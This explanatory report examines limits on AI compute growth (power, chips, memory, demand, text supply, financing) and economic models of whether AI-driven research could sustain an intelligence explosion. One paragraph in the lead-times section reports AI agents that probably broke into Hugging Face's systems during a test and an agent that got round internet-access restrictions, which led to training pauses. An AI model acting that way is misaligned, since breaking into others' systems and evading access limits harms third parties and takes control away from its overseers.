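By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports an earlier rate of one doubling every nine months from 2019 to 2025. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The two current rates imply that computation per watt has improved by about 1.4x a year, compared with the 1.28x that the 2024 forecast assumed.

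The construction schedule suggests a pause, however. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2, the Tennessee site of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, would reach 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July. The next site due to set a record was Google's Goodnight, with 2.0 million in October 2027, when the seven-month trend would give about 3.9 million. Meta's Hyperion was due to reach 3.7 million in January 2028, against about 5.2 million on the trend. A site missing from Epoch's database could still take the record, since the database covers an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute.

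Generating electricity is often easier than delivering it. A gas or solar plant can take less than two years to build, but in 2024 new plants in the United States waited an average of five years to connect to the grid. Transmission lines typically take about ten years and often face political opposition. New transformers can take two years to arrive. Utilities may also object to data centers connecting directly to power plants. When Amazon arranged to draw up to 960 megawatts directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to cap it at 300, arguing that the deal let Amazon avoid its share of grid costs.

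A developer can avoid the queue by generating power on site. SpaceXAI's first Colossus site used mobile generators because the local grid couldn't supply enough power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*. On-site gas power is affordable. Epoch AI estimates that a gas plant costs about $900 per kilowatt to build, or $2,500 with equipment to capture its carbon dioxide. Nobody has yet used that equipment at scale on gas plants. Building and running the more expensive plant adds about 20 per cent to the cost of a $30,000 H100. Epoch AI expected this to reach 40 per cent by 2030, because the price of computation falls faster than the energy it uses. On-site gas also adds to carbon emissions, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all pledged to become carbon neutral by 2030. The other workaround is to train across several sites.

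### Chips and memory

An AI chip needs a processor and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the processors and joins them to the memory in a step called advanced packaging. In 2024, packaging and memory limited production more than processors did. The two million H100s that Nvidia was expected to ship that year would have used only about 5 per cent of TSMC's capacity for that generation of processors.

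A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents. If one developer could get 20 per cent of the supply, the world would need about 100 million. Epoch AI expected the number of chips to grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year and performance per chip by 44 per cent a year, so the computing power produced should grow 1.9x to 2.9x a year.

The actual rate is well inside that range. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023, according to Epoch AI. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect the gap between two generations of Nvidia chips.

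Companies had sold roughly 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, about two-thirds of them during that year. Even if annual sales only double each year, the total will pass 100 million around the end of 2027. The chip forecast therefore looks cautious, though a developer would still have to devote 20 million H100 equivalents to one run. OpenAI had about 1.7 million across all its work at the end of 2025.

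Memory production is harder to expand. In 2024, manufacturers had already sold nearly all the high-bandwidth memory they would make until 2026. Much of the growth in production came from converting capacity that had made ordinary memory, which makes ordinary memory scarcer. Alderson reports on a personal blog that the price of one common type rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. One product's price doesn't establish that AI caused the rise, but the increase is consistent with capacity moving away from ordinary memory. Alderson expects supply to stay tight through 2027 and improve when new factories open in 2028.

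Manufacturers can also build more capacity or reassign what they have. TSMC said in January 2026 that it would spend up to $56 billion that year on expansion, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. Epoch AI estimated that if TSMC devoted all its advanced production to AI chips, the largest possible training run would grow to between 10^30 and 2 × 10^31 FLOP. But phone and computer makers would lose their supply, and packaging and memory production would also have to expand. Apple took about 90 per cent of TSMC's most advanced production in 2023. Google designs its own chips, and Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI counts as 2 million H100 equivalents.

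### Competition from customers

Developers need the same chips to serve customers, and this demand may be growing faster than the supply. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's Blackwell chips could write per second. It modelled a server running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. Calculation speed mostly limits how fast the server reads a prompt, while memory traffic mostly limits how fast it writes an answer. The server can calculate and move data at the same time, so the slower process sets its speed.

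The first version of the model was too optimistic. The team compared it with 111 measured runs and inferred that chips achieve about 65 per cent of their advertised calculation speed and 30 per cent of their advertised memory speed. After these corrections, the team's estimate is that the chips could write 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts, 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts, and 500 million with 128,000-token prompts.

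The team estimated that software engineers would use between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second if all those who already use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta and Apple. The number of tokens that Google and other providers process has grown about tenfold a year, while the team expected capacity to grow 3.4-fold. If those rates continue, demand of 4 billion tokens per second would catch up with supply of 6 billion in about five months. With the longest prompts, demand may already have passed supply.

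The estimate is rough because nobody knows which mix of models produces the tokens, and cheaper models can do some of the work. Capacity for agents also grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, faster than the model predicted but still much less than tenfold. There are signs of a shortage, however. The hourly price of a chip rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, and Axios reported in April that Anthropic's customers were running into usage limits and outages. Usage limits and higher prices are the quickest workaround, but they turn customers away. Developers can also move chips from training to serving customers, which slows work on the next model.

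### Communication delay

Even with unlimited chips, a training run would take some minimum time. The chips process the training text in batches and adjust the model after each one, so the batches have to run in order. Within a batch, the calculation passes through the model's layers in order and then back again, and the chips have to exchange results at each step.

Epoch AI estimated that each step takes at least 13.7 microseconds when the chips are in the same machine. With four steps per layer in each direction, a layer takes about 110 microseconds per batch, which the team rounded up to 120. A larger batch processes more text in each pass, but beyond a certain size the extra text helps very little. The team assumed batches of 60 million tokens, the size that people believe OpenAI used for GPT-4.

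On these assumptions, the largest model that could finish training in nine months has 700 trillion parameters and trains on 14 quadrillion tokens. The run has about 230 million batches, which leaves a tenth of a second for each, enough for about 850 layers. It would use about 6 × 10^31 FLOP, 300 times the 2030 target. Slower communication between machines cuts the limit to about 7 × 10^30 FLOP, still 35 times the target.

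Engineers could raise this limit by putting more chips in each machine, connecting machines directly, or using larger batches. The first two make the network more complex and expensive, and batches larger than the useful size waste computation. This limit is unlikely to matter before 2030.

### When the text runs out

Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would train a model with about 41 trillion parameters on about 820 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the web indexed by search engines holds about 500 trillion tokens after duplicates are removed. The figure could be as low as 100 trillion for collections that already exist, or as high as 3,000 trillion with private data. Epoch AI expected the web to grow by 50 per cent by 2030, to 750 trillion tokens, which would support a run of about 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP.

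Even if developers used every page, 750 trillion tokens would fall just short of the target. FineWeb, a public training dataset, contains only about 15 per cent of the tokens collected for it. If developers kept the same share of the 750 trillion, they would have enough for a run of only about 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

The date of the shortage depends on how fast training datasets grow. The largest known dataset in 2024 had 15 trillion tokens. If compute grows fourfold a year and developers follow the Chinchilla rule, the text they need doubles every year and reaches 500 trillion tokens around 2029. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimates that datasets have recently grown 2.7x a year, which would bring the date forward to about 2028. An earlier Epoch study, *Will we run out of data?* by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, gave a range of 2026 to 2032. DeepSeek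 trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens in 2026, about half the amount expected from yearly doubling since 2024, so at least one major developer's use of text is growing more slowly than the forecasts assume.

One workaround is to use other kinds of data. The internet holds roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. If each image or second is worth 22 tokens of text, together they would add about 440 trillion tokens. But estimates of an image's value range from 2 to 290 tokens, and researchers don't know how much images help a model reason about text.

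Developers can also train on the same text more than once. The top of Epoch's range, 20 quadrillion tokens, assumes that they train on their data ten times and that the tenth pass is as useful as the first. That is generous, so the upper limit of 2 × 10^32 FLOP is much less reliable than the lower one. Developers can also buy access to text. OpenAI has licensed material from publishers including The Atlantic and TIME. Copyright law may matter most for books and newspapers, which are among the best sources.

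A shortage of text would make further pre-training less effective without stopping it, and developers would depend more on text that models write themselves.

### Synthetic data and model collapse

Synthetic data is training material that a model generates. Like reinforcement learning, it works best where a computer can check the result. For its Go program AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind used about 100 times more compute to simulate games than to train the network on them.

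Epoch AI estimated how much compute a developer would need to train a language model on synthetic text. Suppose the developer wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its best existing model, which writes the training text. Reasoning step by step raises the quality of the old model's output to the level of a model with ten times its compute, but it also takes ten times the usual compute per token. Writing a token therefore takes 20 FLOP per parameter instead of two. Under the Chinchilla rule, the new model has about 3.2 times as many parameters. Training it takes six FLOP per parameter for each token, or about 19 for each parameter of the old model. Generating the text thus takes about as much compute as training on it, which roughly doubles the compute for the run. If compute grows fourfold a year, that sets a developer back by about six months.

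The calculation assumes that better reasoning produces text that is as useful for training as human text from a richer source. In 2024 the team knew of no developer who had shown this in pre-training at the largest scale. If the model that judges the text makes mistakes, using more compute will eventually stop improving its quality.

The best-known danger is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models get steadily worse. Suppose that one document in a thousand mentions a rare bird. If a model reproduces this proportion perfectly and writes a thousand documents, there is a 37 per cent chance that none mentions the bird. In that case, a new model trained only on those documents can't learn about the bird, and neither can any model trained on its output. Real models also make errors, which the next generation copies.

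Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that language models can degrade when trained on text written by earlier models. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement for that text, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval buildings with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random tenth of the original data in each generation's training set, performance fell only slightly.

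Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested the condition in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). In their experiments, models got worse when each generation's synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but stayed stable when the researchers added it to all the earlier data. They also proved that a simple statistical model's error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replaces the old, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its starting value if the data accumulates.

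Model collapse is therefore mainly a danger for a developer who discards human text and doesn't filter model output, and developers have little reason to do either. The harder problem is finding and removing the unwanted machine-written text that is spreading across the web when they collect new data. Avoiding collapse also doesn't guarantee improvement, because these experiments tested whether synthetic data does harm, not whether it adds something new, which is what developers who run short of text need.

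### Taking a larger share

The leading developers' compute can grow faster than the chip industry's output for a while, because they use only part of that output. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Adding the AI laboratories within Google and Meta probably still leaves the total under half. Much of the rest runs open models, the work of smaller companies, and systems that recommend videos and advertisements.

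OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If two companies together held 20 per cent of the world's compute and grew fourfold a year while the total tripled, their share would rise by a third each year. It would double in two and a half years and pass 80 per cent in five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world produces chips.

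A single training run has even more room to grow. According to Epoch AI, the largest runs used about 2.5 per cent of the world's installed AI compute in 2025. Compute for these runs was growing 4x to 5x a year, while installed capacity was growing 2.3x. At those rates, a run's share would roughly double every year and reach 20 per cent in about three years, which few developers could devote to one model.

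Growing this way means taking compute from somebody else. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, while five large technology companies own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute. So the developers have to outbid other customers. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025. xAI, a rival developer, had built the sites for its own models.

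### Lead times

Turning money into compute also takes time. Epoch AI argues that the delay between planning a project and using it grows with the size of the investment.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
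| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

The other half of the argument is that investors won't commit everything at once. They don't know what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so they pay for a smaller increase, see what the resulting model earns, and then decide on the next. If each round multiplies investment by ten, investment grows tenfold a year when a round takes one year, but about 2.2x a year when it takes three, even though investors are just as willing to pay.

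The team's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the delay. In 2025 OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2x a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but the delays accumulate from one round to the next and would push the date to around 2035.

The 2025 paper lists several objections to its own argument. Permitting can start before the funding arrives, and SpaceXAI's predecessor xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days. Better benchmarks might show investors what a model will earn before it is on sale. The added delay per tenfold increase might be only about four months. Later evidence supports some of these points. Epoch AI (2025) reported that builders can finish a gigawatt-scale data centre in two years or less. The 2025 paper cited Meta's Hyperion as due in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI's 2026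 list has it reaching 3.7 million H100 equivalents in January 2028.

Developers also haven't waited for the results of each round before committing to more compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple its 2025 figure, and Anthropic signed contracts in April for several gigawatts that will arrive over several years. Part of this growth came from renting existing chips, which avoids the delay of building new capacity. The lead-time argument will be easier to test when the leading developers can no longer grow by taking a larger share of existing chips. It is more convincing for chip factories, which take four to five years to build, than for data centres.

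AI companies delayed some training runs in 2026 for safety reasons, rather than because of shortages. After its agents had probably broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported that in September, after an agent got round restrictions on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. Supply projections don't include decisions like these, so a dip in training compute in 2026 wouldn't by itself show a shortage.

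### Who pays

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of one gigawatt of capacity at up to $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, the 6 GW needed for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would cost about $300 billion, which agrees with Epoch's 2024 estimate of hundreds of billions. The developer could use the site for other work afterwards, so the full amount isn't the cost of a single model.

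Analysts raised their forecasts for AI investment in 2026 from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Epoch AI expected worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, or nearly 1 per cent of world output.

Most of the money has come from Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, whose profits are no longer growing fast enough to keep up with their investment. The five companies' investment has been rising about 70 per cent a year and their cash from operations about 23 per cent. At those rates, investment would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026, according to an Epoch analysis reported by The Decoder. The cash Amazon had left after investment fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in the year to March. The companies are turning to debt, new shares and leasing (FactSet,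 2026), and Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares. This makes them more dependent on lenders and shareholders, who can change their minds before a data centre is finished.

The case for continued investment depends on revenue. In 2024, Epoch AI suggested that models earning over $20 billion in their first year might persuade investors to continue. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. By the end of July it had passed $65 billion, according to a source Reuters cited in August. Anthropic's compute spending was close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter, so its sales seem to cover its compute, though not necessarily its other costs. Serving more customers also takes more compute, so higher sales don't automatically leave more money for training.

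People who finance data centres disagree about whether money is the limit. Based on a discussion with executives at Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which build data centres and rent out the chips, The Information concluded that capital had become the main bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's case that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Both may be right, because a leading developer with rapidly growing sales can raise money on terms that a smaller chip-rental company can't.

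The present growth rate can't last long. If chips give about 30 per cent more calculation per dollar each year, spending must triple every year for compute to grow fourfold. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $9 trillion in 2029, or roughly 9 per cent of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks growth on that scale would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy.

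The world's stock of compute would still grow if spending on chips stopped rising. Suppose companies sell about 33 million H100 equivalents in 2026, two and a half times the 2025 figure, and spending then stays flat while chips provide 30 per cent more compute per dollar each year. The stock would grow by about 80 per cent in 2027, 60 per cent in 2028 and 50 per cent in 2029, before subtracting chips that wear out.

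## Economic models: whether research can advance when compute does not

If compute stops growing quickly, a developer can still look for better methods. This takes researchers, who may be people or AI systems, and compute to test their ideas. A company that can't get more chips may still be able to add researchers, especially if AI can do the work. Several economists have tried to work out how far the extra labour would make up for the missing compute.

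### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if a company can manage with less of one by using more of the other. They are complements if each is of little use alone, like a lorry and its driver. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

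Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe research with a standard formula called a CES function (for constant elasticity of substitution):

output = (γ × K^s + (1 − γ) × L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

K is experimental compute, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

If a laboratory starts with one unit each of labour and compute, weighted equally (γ = 0.5), and increases labour tenfold without adding compute, the gain in output depends on σ. If σ is 0.5, s is −1, and output is 1/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 1.8 times the starting level. If σ is 1, output rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. If σ is 2, s is 0.5, and output is (0.5 + 0.5 × 3.16)², or about 4.3 times the starting level. These gaps widen as labour grows.

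| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | no limit |

At σ = 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double output, because the compute term stays at 0.5 however small the labour term gets. Small changes in these assumptions move the ceiling a lot. At σ = 0.8, the inputs are still complements, but output could rise 16-fold. If σ is 0.5 but compute's weight is only 0.1, output could rise tenfold. So evidence that compute and labour are complements would show that a bottleneck exists, but not how near it is.

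Whitfill and Wu give reasons to expect either result. More researchers, or better ones, can choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small runs, which saves compute. But researchers eventually have to test an idea in a large run, and extra thinking can't replace that test.

### Where the research compute goes

Experiments already take most of the compute that AI companies buy for research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about $500 million of it going to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The total is uncertain because it adds $3 billion that OpenAI reported for training to an estimated $2 billion for research. Epoch inferred the $2 billion from a $1 billion accounting charge by guessing that OpenAI was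 spreading the cost over two years.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs accounted for about 23 per cent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the FLOP than of the spending, because chips often sit idle during research while people wait for results or fix bugs.

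Companies presumably spend this much on experiments because they find them valuable. Cunningham and colleagues reason that if a company buys the cheapest combination of inputs for the research it wants, each input's share of the budget equals its elasticity. A company that spends 60 per cent of its research budget on experimental compute should therefore get about 6 per cent more research from 10 per cent more compute. This holds only for small changes, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if researchers became a hundred times more plentiful, which is the case that matters for AI that does research.

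### Two estimates that point opposite ways

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how companies responded to prices. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use 2^σ times as much compute per researcher, which is 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5 and six times if σ is 2.58. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and analysed them in two ways.

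Measuring compute in FLOP, they found a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. When they instead measured compute in near-frontier experiments, meaning the number of trials a company can run at a scale close to its largest training runs, σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make compute and labour perfect complements.

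The same history produces both answers because the price of a FLOP fell while the price of an experiment rose. If chips become ten times cheaper per FLOP while the largest training run grows a hundredfold, a full-scale trial costs ten times as much. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute relative to wages. If they were buying FLOP, they were spending more on something that had become cheaper, as they would if compute and labour were substitutes. But if they were buying experiments, their spending shifted towards something that had become more expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

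The data are weak, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. They had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch's estimate implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research as on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio distorts the estimates only if the true ratio changed over the decade, because otherwise the error shifts every observation by the same proportion. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the ratio changed.

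This assumption is a bigger problem for the second estimate. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the data contain no variation in one of the two inputs. Whitfill and Wu say the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It fell to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, just within the range for complements, when they calculated compute prices differently.

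The dispute therefore depends on whether useful experiments must grow with the models they are meant to improve. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousand times smaller than the largest, even as models grow, raw FLOP is the better measure. The Delphi forecast is encouraging because it predicted a run's prediction error using 300 times less compute. But there is also evidence that many past methods showed their full value only at large scale.

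Cunningham and colleagues describe the experiment that would settle whether research can advance when compute does not. A company would give its teams random amounts of labour and compute, then compare what they produce. This would be expensive. A company could more cheaply ask its research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both.

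### The software feedback loop

AI could also increase the supply of research labour without any new chips. The argument for a software feedback loop goes like this:

1. AI systems become able to do the work of AI researchers.
2. A developer runs as many copies of them as its chips allow.
3. The copies find methods that make AI more efficient.
4. The same chips can then run more copies, or better ones.
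5. The larger workforce finds the next improvements, and the loop repeats.

Each improvement is usually harder to find than the last, so the loop can slow down. Whether it does depends on the return to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. With a return of 1.5, doubling effort makes the methods 2.8 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.8 times as many copies. That is more than the initial doubling, so progress speeds up. With a return of 0.7, efficiency rises only 1.6-fold, and each round is weaker than the one before.

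Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth of the research organisation Forethought made a version of this argument in 2025. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that put the return between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research, and concludes that diminishing returns alone would probably not stop the loop. But *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses Ho and Whitfill's estimate of about 0.95 for OpenAI, which is just too low to sustain the loop.

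These figures describe the return to research effort as a whole. If compute is fixed and only the number of researchers grows, the loop needs more. Whitfill and Wu derive the condition for each case:

| Compute and labour | What the return to research must exceed |
|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | 1 |
| σ exactly 1, equal weights | 2 |
| σ exactly 1, two-thirds weight on labour | 1.5 |
| Complements (σ below 1) | No return is enough while discoveries get harder |

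The two-thirds weight is Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI. With that weight, the requirement falls within the range of 1.2 to 1.9, and the OpenAI figure of 0.95 is well below it. With equal weights, the whole range is below the requirement. The case for a loop on fixed hardware therefore needs either substitutes or a higher return than most of the estimates give.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher William MacAskill co-wrote, argues from growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. Training compute has been growing about 4.5-fold a year and methods have been improving about threefold, with a further threefold gain from techniques applied after pre-training. Together these give growth of more than thirtyfold a year. If AI's total research labour ever rivals that of humans and keeps growing at anything like this rate, the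 paper expects a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Without the growth in chips, the two kinds of software progress would still give about ninefold growth a year, provided that software can keep improving at that pace, which the bottleneck argument denies.

Some models of the loop don't address compute bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of complementary tasks and examines how fast AI must take over the tasks that only humans can do. The paper states that its model doesn't cover shortages of training or experimental compute, so its results aren't evidence against such a bottleneck.

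Growth also depends on how long each round of the loop takes, which is the focus of Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose every round doubles AI capability. If each round takes six months, capability grows fourfold a year indefinitely. If the first takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into a single year. Ord shows that this runaway growth requires the time per round to shrink rapidly towards zero, which would be difficult for a developer with a fixed stock of chips if every round included a large training run.

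### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure the loop with existing data. They multiply three quantities together and check whether the result is above 1:

- The return to research. The compute needed for a given result has fallen about threefold a year, and companies' staff and chips have each grown about threefold a year. Growth in methods divided by growth in effort is therefore about 1.
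- The response of capability to better methods. They estimate that tenfold more effective compute adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is 6.5 for each unit of its natural logarithm.
- The response of research effort to capability, or how much more research a company gets done when its AI gains one ECI point.

They couldn't measure the last of these directly, so they calculated how large it would have to be for a gain in capability to produce another of the same size with no added compute. The answer is 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5), or about 15 per cent. At that value, one extra point of capability brings 15 per cent more research effort, which makes methods 15 per cent more efficient, which in turn raises capability by 6.5 × 0.15, or about one point.

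For comparison, they estimated what companies have actually gained. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, one extra point leads to about 0.6 of another, which leads to about a third of a point, and so on, for a total of a little over two points including the first. Because each gain is smaller than the one before, the loop amplifies progress that comes from elsewhere but doesn't keep going by itself.

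Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation. Changing one input at a time shows how rough:

| Change | Threshold per ECI point | Estimated gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Methods improve tenfold a year instead of threefold | 7% | 9% |
| Research effort grows ninefold a year instead of threefold | 31% | 9% |
| Tenfold more compute adds 9 ECI points instead of 15 | 26% | 9% |
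| AI has doubled productivity instead of quadrupling it | 15% | 4% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 15% | 17% |

Two of these changes reverse the conclusion, and both are plausible. The tenfold figure for methods comes from one of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list. They also expect the gain per point to be rising, because AI was almost useless to researchers a few years ago. An average over 16 points would hide a recent increase.

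The gain in research effort is the weakest input because it rests on employees' estimates of their own productivity. The paper describes fourfold as very likely too high, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The fourfold figure is also for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point gap comes from a different model. Most importantly, faster engineers don't produce proportionally more research if compute is scarce. In the equal-weight example, quadrupling labour with compute fixed doubles output at σ = 1 and raises it only 1.6-fold at σ = 0.5. These smaller increases would reduce the 9 per cent to about 4 and 3 per cent respectively.

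The return to research is also uncertain. Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and AI agents. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and methods aren't improving that fast, the return is lower than 1.

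Cunningham and colleagues consider the capability response the best measured, but the released models give some reason to doubt the estimate of 6.5. GPT-4.5 came out nearly two years after GPT-4 and probably used about ten times the pre-training compute, yet it scored only 11 ECI points higher. If the estimate were right for this pair, the extra compute and nearly two years of better methods should have produced a much larger gap.

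Even a loop that passed the test might soon slow down if AI helped with only part of the work. Suppose half the compute in a training run goes on a process that AI agents can optimise and half on one they can't. Making the first process a hundred times more efficient would roughly halve the compute the run needs, and further improvements to it would save little more. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst of progress a growth spurt. They expect agents to help most where a computer can easily check the result, such as in making a program run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model.

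### Naam's case and the replies

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculated a much smaller shortfall, with 9 per cent per ECI point against a threshold of 15. The choice of productivity figure could account for the difference. Their formula gives about 2 per cent per ECI point, or a seventh of the threshold, with a productivity gain of 1.4 times, the lowest in METR's survey.

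Naam's main evidence is OpenAI's record of how its models did on its own research tasks in the first seven months of 2026. The models succeeded without help on 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The task length at which they succeeded 80 per cent of the time was roughly 15 minutes, and the July figure was no higher than the figure for the whole period. On METR's coding benchmark, the same measure had been three hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam accepts that the two sets of tasks aren't comparable, but thinks the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. He also notes that, according to Anthropic, AI worked with people on, or led, more than 90 per cent of the company's research tasks but completed none entirely on its own.

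He adds that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. If that relationship held, doubling the number of experiments would take about a thousand times as many tokens. But the number of chips also limits how many experiments a researcher can run, and the extra tokens may have gone into choosing better experiments. The figure is therefore at least as consistent with compute being the bottleneck as with agents being of little help.

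In October, Naam considered whether millions of AI researchers working in parallel could make up for the limits of each one. In Davidson and Eth's illustrative model, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues assume in a 2026 paper that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, with the level of software held fixed. A thousand times as many researchers is about ten doublings, which would give about a thousand times the output under the first assumption and about 14,000 times the speed of software improvement under the second. Naam thinks the best evidence on large teams of agents points to logarithmic returns or worse. With logarithmic returns, each doubling adds the same amount, so ten doublings add only ten times as much as one.

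Naam distinguishes between using many agents to solve many separate problems, which works well, and using them to solve a harder problem than one agent could. OpenAI said that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on the proof it announced for the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. He replies that this figure shows how many agents OpenAI ran, but not how much the later ones contributed.

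METR's test with the NanoGPT speedrun is consistent with his view. Cunningham and colleagues report that agents at first found cheap ways to speed up the training program, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run on one small task, so it is suggestive at most.

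The replies to Naam rely on more recent evidence of what AI has done inside companies. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, by the economist Noah Smith, summarises the debate. METR examined internal data from Anthropic and concluded that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration in AI progress in late 2025. It guessed that AI itself caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. This contradicts Naam's claim that there is no sign of acceleration. However, METR used Anthropic's private capability index and data that outsiders can't check. AI can also speed up research a good deal without the loop becoming self-sustaining.

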